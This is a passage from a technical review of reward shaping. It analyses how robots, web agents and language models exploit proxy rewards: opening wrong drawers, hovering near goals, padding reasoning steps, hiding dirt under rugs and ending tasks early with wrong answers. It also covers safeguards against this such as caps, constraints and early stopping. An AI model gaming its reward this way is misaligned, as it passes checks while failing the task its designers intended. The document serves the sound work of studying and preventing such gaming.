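Whether Robometer training improved the robot depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer. In a kitchen this is a nuisance, but in a pharmacy it could easily be worse than opening no drawer. If each wrong-object failure offsets the value of $c$ successes, Robometer training changes the task return by $10.2 - 10.9c$, which is negative when $c$ is above about 0.94. Training on true completion lowers the return only when $c$ is above 8.7.

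### Why the flaw was easy to miss

The standard test of a reward model is how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was 0.539 when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

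The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, about 17% for this policy. The other 83% are mostly attempts where the robot achieves very little, and Robometer separates these from successes with an AUROC of about 0.91. Even if it ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still be about 0.76.

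Robometer's scores seem to reflect the kind of task but not which object the instruction names. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

### What grows under training

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability of an attempt $\tau$ under the initial policy and $r(\tau)$ is its score, the best policy for this objective is

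$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Optimisation makes each attempt more or less common according to its score. When it is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common if and only if its average score is above the average for the attempts it can replace.

On the drawer task, training can replace any other kind of attempt with a wrong-object failure. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt got the average score for its type, then with $\beta = 0.5$ successes would grow from 17% to 30% of attempts, wrong-object failures would grow from 14% to 23%, and the rest would shrink from 69% to 47%. The measured shares after training were 27% for successes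 and 25% for wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures can become more common even if the model scores them below successes, as long as it scores them well above the remaining failures.

On these averages, a policy that always succeeded would score slightly above one that always opened the wrong drawer, so the reward still favours success over this failure. In a second version of the task, with a different layout and initial policy, successes averaged 0.63 and wrong-object failures 0.70, so strong optimisation should replace successes with wrong-object failures. Success still rose by 8.4 points in the full training runs on that layout. But it fell in both runs of a more restricted kind of training, where the robot could choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy and settled on the highest-scoring ones. The same reward model can therefore produce the classical decline in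 success when optimisation goes far enough.

In a second, harder test of the rule, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Of the near-red and bright red cubes, Robometer gave a higher score to whichever was taken from the second of two positions. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted before training that wrong stacks would become more common only if the decoy was in the second position. With a near-red decoy there, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the two cubes were swapped, training with the same reward model and algorithm eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%. Wrong stacks also disappeared in a third arrangement, which returned the target to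 the first position but split training between a near-red and a blue decoy.

Designers can use the rule as a check before training. They run the initial policy for 120 to 512 attempts, far fewer than a training run takes. They then label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the average scores. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of the main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. In the restricted kind of training on the drawer, the gap between the average score for wrong-object failures and the overall average correlated at 0.80 with how much those failures grew. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10 with that growth.

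The check can only find kinds of failure that someone has already named. Luo and colleagues knew to look for attempts involving the wrong object, partly because Robometer's developers had already found that RoboReward gave them high scores. The check would need a separate category to catch a robot that opened the right drawer but crushed what was inside.

### Putting the other objects back

Limiting how far training moves the policy from its starting point doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-object failures grew steadily with that distance. Luo and colleagues instead removed the changes that Robometer was rewarding by mistake. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final state, moved every object not named in the instruction back to where it began, rendered the images again and scored them with the same Robometer. An attempt that opened the upper drawer now looked as if nothing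 had happened.

The average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The physical arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the final state again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

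The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training. It also hides information that may matter from the reward model. In the earlier example of a robot with a vase in its way, the instruction doesn't name the vase, so the re-rendered image would show it intact even after the robot had broken it. The method stops the robot from earning reward for moving the wrong object, but it can't make the robot careful with that object.

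### Scoring the move instead of the state

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces another weakness of progress scores to how they are defined. A score such as "70% done" has a clear meaning only when the scene matches a stage of a successful demonstration, and it may match none after the robot has spilled the liquid or pushed the object off the table. Even a scene that looks like a late stage may have resulted from a bad move. A progress score can stay high when a gripper is close to its target, whether it is approaching correctly, has stalled, or is about to overshoot.

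Dream2Reward scores the change between two moments instead. It learns from successful demonstrations alone. Given the recent images and the instruction, a network predicts the image features that a successful robot would produce a fixed number of steps later. Subtracting the current features gives the predicted change, and the reward compares this with the change that really occurred. The first part of the comparison is the cosine $a$ of the angle between the two changes. The second part, $m$, compares their sizes. It equals the smaller size divided by the larger, so it is 1 if they match and 0.5 if one is twice the other. The reward for the step is

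$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1 - m)$$

with the result limited to the range from −1 to 1. A move in the right direction and of the right size earns 1, and one of half the right size earns 0.35. Standing still when the robot should be moving earns about −0.3, and a full-sized move in the opposite direction earns −1. The network makes its prediction before seeing where the robot ended up, so a plausible-looking final scene can't influence it.

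Like the cosine reward in FeUdal Networks, this one rewards direction, but the size term stops the robot from earning full reward for tiny movements. Because $m$ multiplies the cosine, a retreat four times the predicted size earns only −0.475, less than half the penalty for a retreat of the predicted size. If each move were scored separately, a robot could make four correct moves for a total of 4, undo them all in one large move and still be 3.5 ahead. In practice the scored intervals overlap and the designers rescale the rewards before training, so this loop may not produce a net gain. But the formula isn't potential-based and doesn't guarantee that a loop earns zero total reward.

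Zhang, Zeng and colleagues report that their reward separates successes from failures better than progress scores do, and that policies trained on it show less reward hacking and perform better, including on four tabletop tasks with a real robot. This supports the case against progress scores for moves that go wrong in direction or size. The support is less clear for opening the wrong drawer, because pulling out the upper drawer is a smooth movement of about the right size, and the reward is low only if the network correctly identifies the middle drawer from the instruction. The reward also compares learned features, so it may share the weakness of latent distances, where irrelevant differences between images can outweigh relevant ones.

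### Subgoals as a reward for web agents

A web-browsing agent may need a dozen clicks to complete a task, and it learns whether it succeeded only at the end. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, a method that uses subgoals to provide a denser reward. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first splits each task into subgoals, usually four. For example, the subgoals for finding the total on an invoice are to go to the invoices page, search for the invoice number, open the invoice and read the total. The same model then reviews recorded attempts and marks when the agent achieved each subgoal.

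These marks become a progress label that rises in a straight line between one completed subgoal and the next. If the agent completes the second of four subgoals at step 5 and the third at step 9, its progress is 0.5 at step 5, 0.625 at step 7 and 0.75 at step 9. The last stretch runs to the end of the attempt, so that the agent also gets credit for finishing up. A second network, the potential critic $P$, learns to predict the labels from the actions so far, the current page and the instruction $g$. The reward for each step is then

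$$r'_t = r_t + 0.3\left[P(s_{t+1}, g) - P(s_t, g)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

This resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the discount and doesn't set the last potential to zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does. With no discount, the shaping rewards over a whole attempt add up to 0.3 times the net rise in $P$. Clicking back and forth therefore earns nothing as long as the critic stays fixed. A failed attempt that looks complete gets at most 0.3, while a success earns 1 from the task reward alone.

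A near miss still earns more than an attempt that gets stuck at the start. MiRA also penalises departures from a reference policy, so we can use the rule from *CriticHack* to estimate whether training would make near misses more common. MiRA's agent began with a success rate of about 31%. If each success earned 1.3 and most failures earned nothing, the average reward would be about 0.4. This is above the 0.3 for a near miss, so near misses should not become more common. They would if the weight were above about 0.45 instead of 0.3. But on a task that the agent never completes, a near miss earns more than any other outcome, whatever the weight.

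Wang and colleagues took three precautions against exploitation. They derived the shaping signal only from attempts that ended in success, so that a subgoal is rewarded only if it accompanies real success. They trained a separate critic to estimate the agent's chance of finishing, using only final outcomes. They chose the weight of 0.3 by testing values from 0.1 to 0.8 on held-out tasks and comparing success rates, not progress scores.

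A 12-billion-parameter open model trained with MiRA succeeded on 43.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a test covering five kinds of website. The same model reached 30.9% after imitating demonstrations and 35.1% with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method. Removing the potential critic from MiRA cut its success rate to about 35%, so the dense reward accounts for roughly eight percentage points, or 13 tasks.

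The types of failure also changed. The share of attempts in which the agent got stuck partway fell from about 33% after imitation to 21%, but the share in which it stopped and gave a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues say this happened with all their trained agents, because training rewards successful endings and so encourages the agent to stop before it is sure. They also blame the language model that judged success, which often checked that the agent had reached the right page but not the details of its answer. In that case the fault lies more in the substitute for the task reward, which could give a nearly correct attempt the full 1, than in the shaping.

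Part of the rise may come from agents reaching the end more often. Wang and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no training, a checklist of subgoals to consult while it worked. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, and its wrong endings rose from 9.5% to 12.0%, although it had no reward to exploit.

The subgoals passed a test much like the one Robometer passed, as the share completed predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. Yet about a fifth of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed. *CriticHack* suggests checking how the progress score ranks those attempts in particular, because an overall AUROC of 0.84 could hide the same kind of flaw as Robometer's 0.850.

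### A progress score for the first steps only

VLLR, which Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) present in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, relies much less on the progress score. A language model splits a household task into subgoals, and a vision-language model estimates progress from the robot's camera. The robot earns reward only when the estimate passes its previous maximum, so it can't earn more by undoing progress and then repeating it.

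A running maximum is vulnerable to brief errors. If the model mistakes another object for the laptop the robot is looking for, the estimate may jump to 0.9 for a moment, and the robot earns almost nothing for real progress afterwards. Yong and colleagues therefore compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours in time and discard isolated peaks. This works for momentary mistakes but wouldn't help if the robot opened the wrong drawer, because the drawer stays open and the score stays high.

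The robot receives these rewards for only the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps, to give its value estimates a sensible starting point. After that, it trains on task success, which has the larger weight, and on a bonus for being confident in its own actions. The rewards stop early because of the cost of running the vision-language model, but this also means the policy never trains on the progress score directly. This is close to Wiewiora's advice to use a potential as an initial guess. The benefit is correspondingly modest. In tests that removed one component at a time, the progress score mainly made the robot finish faster, while the confidence bonus did more for its success rate.

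### Does dense supervision reduce reward hacking?

Two surveys from 2026 give designers of language-model training opposite advice. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that reward hacking arises because a single score compresses a complicated objective too much. If training rewards only the final answer, for example, a lucky guess earns as much as a sound argument. They recommend supervising each step of the work and using many criteria. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues warn that every added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to hack.

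In support of their position, Wang, Tian and colleagues cite work in which feedback on parts of an answer aligned models better than one score for the whole. They also cite work on process reward models, which grade each step of a solution and can penalise a faulty step that happens to lead to the right answer. This is evidence that step-by-step feedback catches errors an outcome check misses. It is weaker evidence about hacking, because average results can improve even when new exploits appear, as the drawer task shows.

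Yang, Jiang and colleagues cite a more direct finding by Cheng and colleagues, who traced hacking with process reward models largely to summing the scores of all later steps. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 1.9. Adding two empty but harmless steps that score 0.9 each raises it to 3.7. Cheng and colleagues substantially reduced the hacking by valuing a solution by its worst remaining step instead, which is 0.2 with or without the padding. Padding exploits the sum in the same way as the loops and hovering in earlier examples, so the finding is stronger evidence against summing step scores than against using them. The broader claim that sparse rewards are harder to hack rests on the argument that they offer fewer openings to exploit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues concede that a model trained on sparse rewards can still be right for the wrong reasons.

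The experiments in *CriticHack* include sparse and dense versions of both a true reward and a learned one, though they weren't designed to settle this question. The table shows the percentage-point changes in success and wrong-object failures.

| Source of the reward | One score per attempt | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| True completion | +13.9 success, +1.6 wrong object | +13.3 success, −1.6 wrong object |
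| Robometer | +10.2 success, +10.9 wrong object | +5.7 success, +11.1 wrong object |

Wrong-object failures depended on the source of the score and hardly at all on how often the agent received it. Making the score denser neither corrected a mistaken score nor introduced a mistake into a true one, which counts against both pieces of advice in their simple form. The comparison is rough, because the dense version of true completion started from a different policy and drawer layout, and each entry rests on only three to five training runs.

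Much of the disagreement comes from using "dense" for two kinds of reward. Grading each step can add information about the task that the final check lacks, such as whether the argument was sound. A bonus for getting closer to a subgoal adds an incentive but no information about whether the subgoal was worth reaching. The first survey's case rests mainly on step-by-step grades, while the second survey's warning applies best to subgoal bonuses, which a HIRO-style worker also trains on.

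## Tying the reach reward to the task reward

A designer who can't make the reach reward accurate can still limit how much it influences the agent. The usual ways of doing this all require information about the task that designers often lack when training starts.

### Fixed and shrinking weights

The simplest way to limit the reach reward is to multiply its return by a small fixed weight $b$. In the robot-and-door table, finishing beats hovering only if $b$ is below 1/30. To calculate this threshold, the designer needs to know the return of a policy that training hasn't found yet and the return of a failure that people may not have thought of.

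A tiny weight is safer but may be too small for the algorithm to learn from. The wandering robot gets through the door one time in ten, so its task return varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose a policy change raises the reach return by 5. At $b = 0.001$, this adds 0.005 to the total, and it takes about 3,600 attempts to reduce the random error in the average task return to that size. At $b = 0.03$, it adds 0.15, and four attempts are enough. The useful weights may therefore lie just below a threshold that the designer doesn't know.

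In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried several fixed weights on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states in a few Atari games. No weight helped consistently. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge.

Shrinking the weight to zero during training avoids a permanent bias. If $b$ falls steadily from 0.05 to 0, hovering scores highest for the first third of training and finishing scores highest after that. But by then the robot may have settled into hovering and stopped trying anything else, so it may not learn to finish. The schedule also has to suit the task. When Chen and colleagues let an algorithm set the weight, it reduced the bonus over time in most games but increased it late in training in some. In Carnival, the score jumped when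 this happened.

### Capping the total

Capping the total reach reward for an attempt requires less knowledge. If success is worth 1 and the weighted reach return can't exceed 0.5, hovering earns at most 0.5 and finishing earns at least 1, whatever the time limit. If even a good policy succeeds only 40% of the time, the cap has to be below 0.4. The bonus in MiRA, a method for web agents, has a similar limit. Capping the reward for each step doesn't work this way, because a hovering robot can collect the capped reward again and again.

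The cap and the weight $b$ have to be chosen together. With a cap of 0.5 and $b = 0.05$, wandering, finishing and hovering all reach the cap, so the bonus doesn't favour any of them over the others. With the same cap and $b = 0.005$, they earn bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45, so the bonus still encourages a wandering robot to approach the door.

### Paying only for success

The designer can also give the bonus only if the attempt succeeds. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on language models that solve mathematics problems. Its method, DIVER, rewards variety instead of nearness to a goal. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and each correct answer earns a bonus for differing from the other seven in wording or formulas.

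DIVER caps this bonus for each answer, reduces its weight during training and gives no bonus for wrong answers. Giving the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, made answers much longer and sharply reduced test performance. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. With the bonus restricted to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 43 on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7 for a similar training method without the bonus.

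The potential-based form of the bonus did not prevent this failure, although Hu and colleagues prove a theorem that it preserves the best policies. They define the potential as an answer's diversity, so the shaping rewards add up to

$$\gamma^T d(\text{answer}) - d(\text{question}) = \gamma^T d(\text{answer})$$

where $d$ is diversity, $T$ is the length of the answer, and the question has a diversity of zero. This is the leftover final potential that Grześ warned about, and here it makes up the whole bonus.

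DIVER's training algorithm may have made matters worse by how it scales rewards. It subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the bonus's weight, so neither a small fixed weight nor a shrinking one would reduce the bonus's effect on training for such problems.

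In the robot example, rewarding only success reduces the return from hovering to zero. But it also removes the early guidance the reach reward was meant to provide, because a robot that gets closer to the door and still fails receives no reward.

It can also encourage delay. At $b = 0.05$, a robot that hovers until the last moment and then goes through the door earns about 5.5, compared with 4 for finishing at once. Even if it misses the deadline one time in ten, it still averages 4.95, while its task return drops to 0.9. Capping the total reach reward at 0.5 corrects this, because the late robot then averages 1.35 and the prompt one earns 1.5.

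### Requiring a minimum task return

Constrained training replaces the choice of weight with a condition on the task return. Writing $J(\pi)$ for a policy's task return and $H(\pi)$ for its reach return, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) + bH(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The agent may collect as much reach reward as it likes, as long as it does the task at least as well as a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Standard reinforcement learning can't enforce such a condition directly, so the algorithm introduces a multiplier $\alpha \ge 0$ and trains the policy to maximise

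$$(1+\alpha)J(\pi) + bH(\pi)$$

After each round of training, it adjusts the multiplier:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \alpha - \eta\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. $\alpha$ rises when the policy falls short of the reference, so the task reward counts for more, and falls when the policy exceeds it. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so this is the same as giving the reach return a weight of $b/(1+\alpha)$.

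Suppose $b = 0.05$, the robot hovers, and the reference always finishes. The shortfall is 1, so with $\eta = 0.01$ the multiplier rises by 0.01 per round. After about 50 rounds it passes 0.5 and the effective weight drops below 1/30, which makes finishing the better policy without anyone having to know that threshold.

The reference determines how much protection this gives. The table shows the best policy the constraint allows at $b = 0.05$ if the robot may vary its behaviour between attempts.

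| Reference policy | Minimum task return | Best policy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Always finishes | 1 | Finish every time |
| Wanders | 0.1 | Finish one time in ten and hover otherwise |
| Hovers | 0 | Hover every time |

With a weak reference, the robot can satisfy the constraint and still fail nearly always.

### A reference trained on the task alone

Chen and colleagues wanted to require the best possible task return, but that return is unknown during training. Their algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), approximates it with a second policy that trains only on the task reward. The two policies take turns. One collects attempts while the other learns from them, and they swap roles when the objective stops improving. The algorithm updates $\alpha$ each time the mixed-reward policy finishes its turn. Learning from another policy's attempts works only if the two policies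 behave similarly, so EIPO limits how much they can differ.

A small navigation task shows how the multiplier behaves. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a spot at the top of a map. Dots in a corridor at the bottom change position in every attempt, so they always look new. Over five runs, an agent with a fixed novelty bonus did worse than one with no bonus, because the dots distracted it. EIPO did better than both. Its multiplier fell for the first half million steps, while the agent explored, and began to rise after about a million steps, once the agent had found the task reward.

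On 61 Atari games, the researchers measured the chance that a training run with one method beats a run with another. A fixed novelty bonus beat task-only training with probability 0.49, so on average it didn't help. EIPO beat task-only training with probability 0.65 and beat a shrinking bonus with probability 0.59. Another method, which kept its two policies similar but had no constraint, did no better than a fixed bonus. This suggests the constraint accounts for much of EIPO's advantage.

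EIPO has not been shown to work as well with other bonuses unless its settings are changed. Its gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus and the same settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that the starting value of $\alpha$ and its step size may need to be tuned for each bonus.

### A reference trained on the heuristic alone

In robotics, a policy trained only on the task reward is often a poor reference. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) instead uses a reference trained only on the heuristic reward, a dense reward that a designer writes by hand and that often includes distances. In its algorithm, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), the reference and the policy being trained each collect half of the attempts, and both learn from all of them. Early estimates of how to change $\alpha$ were unstable,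 so HEPO uses the median of the last eight estimates.

The experiments compared HEPO with other methods on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method. The task reward was distance travelled, tracking accuracy or simple success, depending on the task. HEPO beat training on the carefully engineered heuristic reward alone with a probability of 62%. EIPO and adding the task reward to the heuristic with a fixed weight of 1 both did slightly worse than the heuristic alone. In further tests on three tasks, HEPO did notably worse when its reference policy was trained only on the task reward.

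Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone in these tests, and Lee and colleagues conclude that its guarantee rarely holds in practice. That doesn't follow, because the guarantee is about which policy is best, not how fast an agent learns. The test also used the heuristic reward as the potential. In the Ant task, that heuristic already includes a reward for progress, so the shaped reward rewarded increases in progress. A potential such as minus the distance might have done better.

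In a second experiment, twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a heuristic reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Half tried out their drafts with HEPO and half with an ordinary algorithm that used the heuristic alone. The researchers then trained both methods on all twelve final versions. On a scale where 1 is the result of the original expert-written heuristic, the middle half of the runs averaged 0.94 with HEPO and 0.44 with the ordinary algorithm. HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve rewards. Some students had weighted the terms badly, and two had given the distance term the wrong sign, so the robot earned more for moving away from the cabinet.

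This is good evidence that the full method tolerates bad rewards, but it doesn't show how much the constraint contributed. HEPO also trains on the task reward, and the experiment with students' rewards didn't compare it with a method that simply adds the task reward to the heuristic.

HEPO's results still depended on the heuristic. Across the twelve rewards, its average score correlated at 0.9 with the average score from training on the heuristic alone. One possible reason is that the constraint only requires HEPO to do as well as a policy trained only on the heuristic. In the robot example, that policy might hover and never get through the door. EIPO has the opposite weakness, since its reference policy may still be wandering when the task reward is sparse. Lee and colleagues also say that HEPO isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy, and that training two policies could take too much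 memory for large language models.

Neither team tested a two-level agent. A HIRO-style worker would need an estimate of the task return that results from its actions, which it doesn't normally receive. CHER makes the manager take the worker's reward into account, but it doesn't supply this estimate. Both of the worker's policies would also have to follow the same manager, or comparing them would partly measure the quality of their subgoals.

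### Penalising known exploits

A designer who knows how an agent might cheat can penalise that behaviour directly. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover a patch with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt and picking it up both raise the reading. The task return is the number of patches delivered to the bin.

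The baseline robot trained on changes in the sensor reading, plus a potential-based reward for approaching the nearest dirt or the bin. Its final policy covered two patches and delivered none. A second robot trained on the same rewards but lost 2 points for each patch it covered and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Its final policy covered nothing and delivered two patches. Both robots finished with a sensor reading of 23 out of 24, so the reading alone couldn't distinguish them.

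Osei describes the penalty as a fixed multiplier, so it works like a fixed weight and doesn't adjust to the task return. The analysis rests on an exact identity. The robot must cover, deliver or abandon every patch that disappears from the sensor's view, so

$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

where the cost counts covered and abandoned patches. If the designer sets a hard limit $K$ on the cost, the number of deliveries can't be lower than the sensor gain minus $K$. A robot that does nothing satisfies this too, and the experiments didn't include a hard limit.

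The identity also shows how much knowledge the penalty contains. Ignoring the discount and the shaping reward, a robot with penalty $\lambda$ earns

$$\text{sensor gain} - \lambda \times \text{cost} = \text{deliveries} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{cost}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, this is exactly the task return. The robot never receives the task reward during training, but the sensor and the cost together determine it. A designer who can write such a cost can nearly always write the task reward instead. Most tasks also have exploits that are harder to list than these.

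The results are also limited to one layout and one final policy for each robot. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the baseline, so the penalty alone probably wasn't enough.

The reported counts contain some errors. The paper describes the penalised robot as never abandoning dirt, but lists a cost of 1 for a policy that covered nothing, which means the robot ended the attempt carrying a patch of dirt. The baseline's sensor reading rose by 3, from 20 to 23, but the check of the identity gives a rise of 2.

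### Learning the reward from the task return

Instead of choosing a weight for a fixed bonus, an algorithm can learn the bonus itself. It alternates between training the agent on the current bonus and changing the bonus so that further training will improve the task return. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, derive a simple form of this second step. Leaving out a factor for how often the agent visits each state, the bonus $R_\phi$ changes in the direction

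$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\phi\left(R_\phi(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[R_\phi(s,a')\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the task advantage, which measures how much better action $a$ was for the task than the policy's average action in state $s$. The update raises the bonus for actions that helped the task and lowers it for actions that hurt it. If the robot sometimes walks through the door and sometimes stops in front of it, stopping has a negative advantage and its bonus falls.

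If the robot has never got through, every advantage is zero and the bonus doesn't change. Devidze and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind can fail for that reason. Their method, EXPLORS, adds a second bonus of $\lambda/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for visiting a state, where $N(s)$ grows with the number of visits. This keeps the agent exploring until it finds some task reward.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, restrict the bonus to a weighted sum of events that the designer lists. In one of their tasks, an agent finds apples and poison, and the task reward of 1 or −1 arrives ten steps later. The algorithm calculates the directions in which the bonus and the task reward would each change the policy, and adjusts the weights to reduce the angle between them. The agent can then learn from an immediate bonus for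 the apple. They report faster learning than with competing methods in five test environments.

Both methods fit the bonus to the next small change in the policy. A bonus that is right for a robot that still wanders may be wrong for one that already reaches the door, so the algorithm has to keep updating the bonus. A new worker trained for a long time on a frozen bonus could still converge to a wrong optimum.

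### Stopping before the task return falls

Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged and limits how far training can push it. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule from the polytope in which each policy is a point. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy after step $i$ of training, $\eta^{\pi_i}$ its point in the polytope and $R_1$ the proxy reward, scaled to length 1 after the projection. Training should stop at the first step where

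$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin\theta$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of movement, and $\theta$ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. In the earlier example, sliding along a side of the polytope gained 0.5 of proxy return per unit. If $\theta$ is 50°, the threshold is 0.77, so training stops before the slide. If $\theta$ is 20°, the threshold is 0.34, so training continues.

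The rule has to be cautious because the designer knows only the size of the angle, not its direction. The same slide loses 0.34 of true return per unit if the true reward is 50° to one side of the proxy, and gains 0.98 per unit if it is 50° to the other side. The rule stops in both cases, so it sometimes misses a large improvement.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same small environments where 19.3% of the data points had shown a drop. It prevented every drop, but the policies lost on average 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment's type and size. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule is therefore most useful when a drop would do serious harm. The researchers also derive a training objective that doesn't depend on choosing a stopping point. It maximises the worst true return over all rewards within the angle $\theta$.

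The rule's guarantee depends on $\theta$ being large enough. If the angle between the reach reward and the true reward is larger than the designer assumed, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. A designer can estimate the angle from expert judgements of the true reward or, if the reward was learned, from the amount of data used to learn it. The rule also requires the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in a large environment, and the estimates are noisy. For a neural-network worker, the designer can instead test the task return regularly and keep the best policy, but this has no guarantee and requires a way to measure success.

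### When the robot has never succeeded

Suppose a robot gets through the door once in 1,000 attempts and the algorithm updates the policy after every 500. About 61% of these batches contain no success. The designer needs about 12,000 attempts with each policy to distinguish one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts from one that succeeds twice. The table shows what each safeguard does before the first success.

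| Safeguard | Effect before the first success |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight | The agent trains on the reach reward alone, whatever the weight |
| Shrinking weight | The reach reward fades on schedule, even if the agent still needs it |
| Cap | The agent gets guidance until it reaches the cap |
| Payment only for success | The agent gets no reward |
| EIPO or HEPO | Both task returns are zero, so the multiplier doesn't change |
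| Penalty on known exploits | The penalty still works, but only on those exploits |
| Learned bonus | The bonus doesn't change, though EXPLORS still rewards exploration |
| Early stopping by angle | The rule still works if the designer has a reliable limit on the angle |

The methods that adjust to the task return therefore can't help when the agent depends most on the reach reward. HEPO is less affected by this problem than EIPO if its heuristic is good enough to produce some successes. Early stopping doesn't need successes during training, but a designer who knows little about the task may have to assume a large angle. At 80°, the rule requires 98% of the fastest possible gain, so it may stop training almost as soon as the policy reaches a side of the polytope.

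In this situation it makes sense to produce some successes first, either with demonstrations, as in the cleaning gridworld, or by starting some attempts close to the goal. The designer should then also check the task return from the normal starting positions, because a robot that succeeds from easy starts can still get stuck elsewhere.

### What to log

The total training reward can hide the failures that these safeguards are meant to prevent, such as an agent that stops finishing the task and hovers near the goal instead. Each part of the reward therefore needs to be logged separately, before any weighting, capping or rescaling.

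| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Task return and success rate in separate tests | Whether the agent is getting better at the real task |
| Unweighted reach return | A Goodhart failure, if it rises while the task return falls |
| Number of successes in each batch | Whether the estimates of task return mean anything |
| Current weight or multiplier | A constraint the agent can't meet, if the multiplier keeps rising |
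| Task return of the reference policy | A constraint that demands too little |
| Share of subgoals reached, and task success when the agent reaches them all | Whether the worker is missing its subgoals or the manager is choosing poor ones |
| Task reward gained or lost during each subgoal | Damage on the way to a subgoal, such as a broken vase |
| Length of each attempt and what ended it | Hovering, looping, deliberate falls or padded answers |
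| Distance travelled and net progress | Looping, if the robot travels far but gets no closer |

Some of these patterns have more than one explanation. A constant multiplier may mean that the policy matches its reference or that neither policy has ever succeeded, and the number of successes distinguishes the two. If the worker reaches a high share of its subgoals but the task success rate is low, the manager is probably choosing poor subgoals. But if the task reward also drops during individual subgoals, the worker may be reaching good subgoals in harmful ways.

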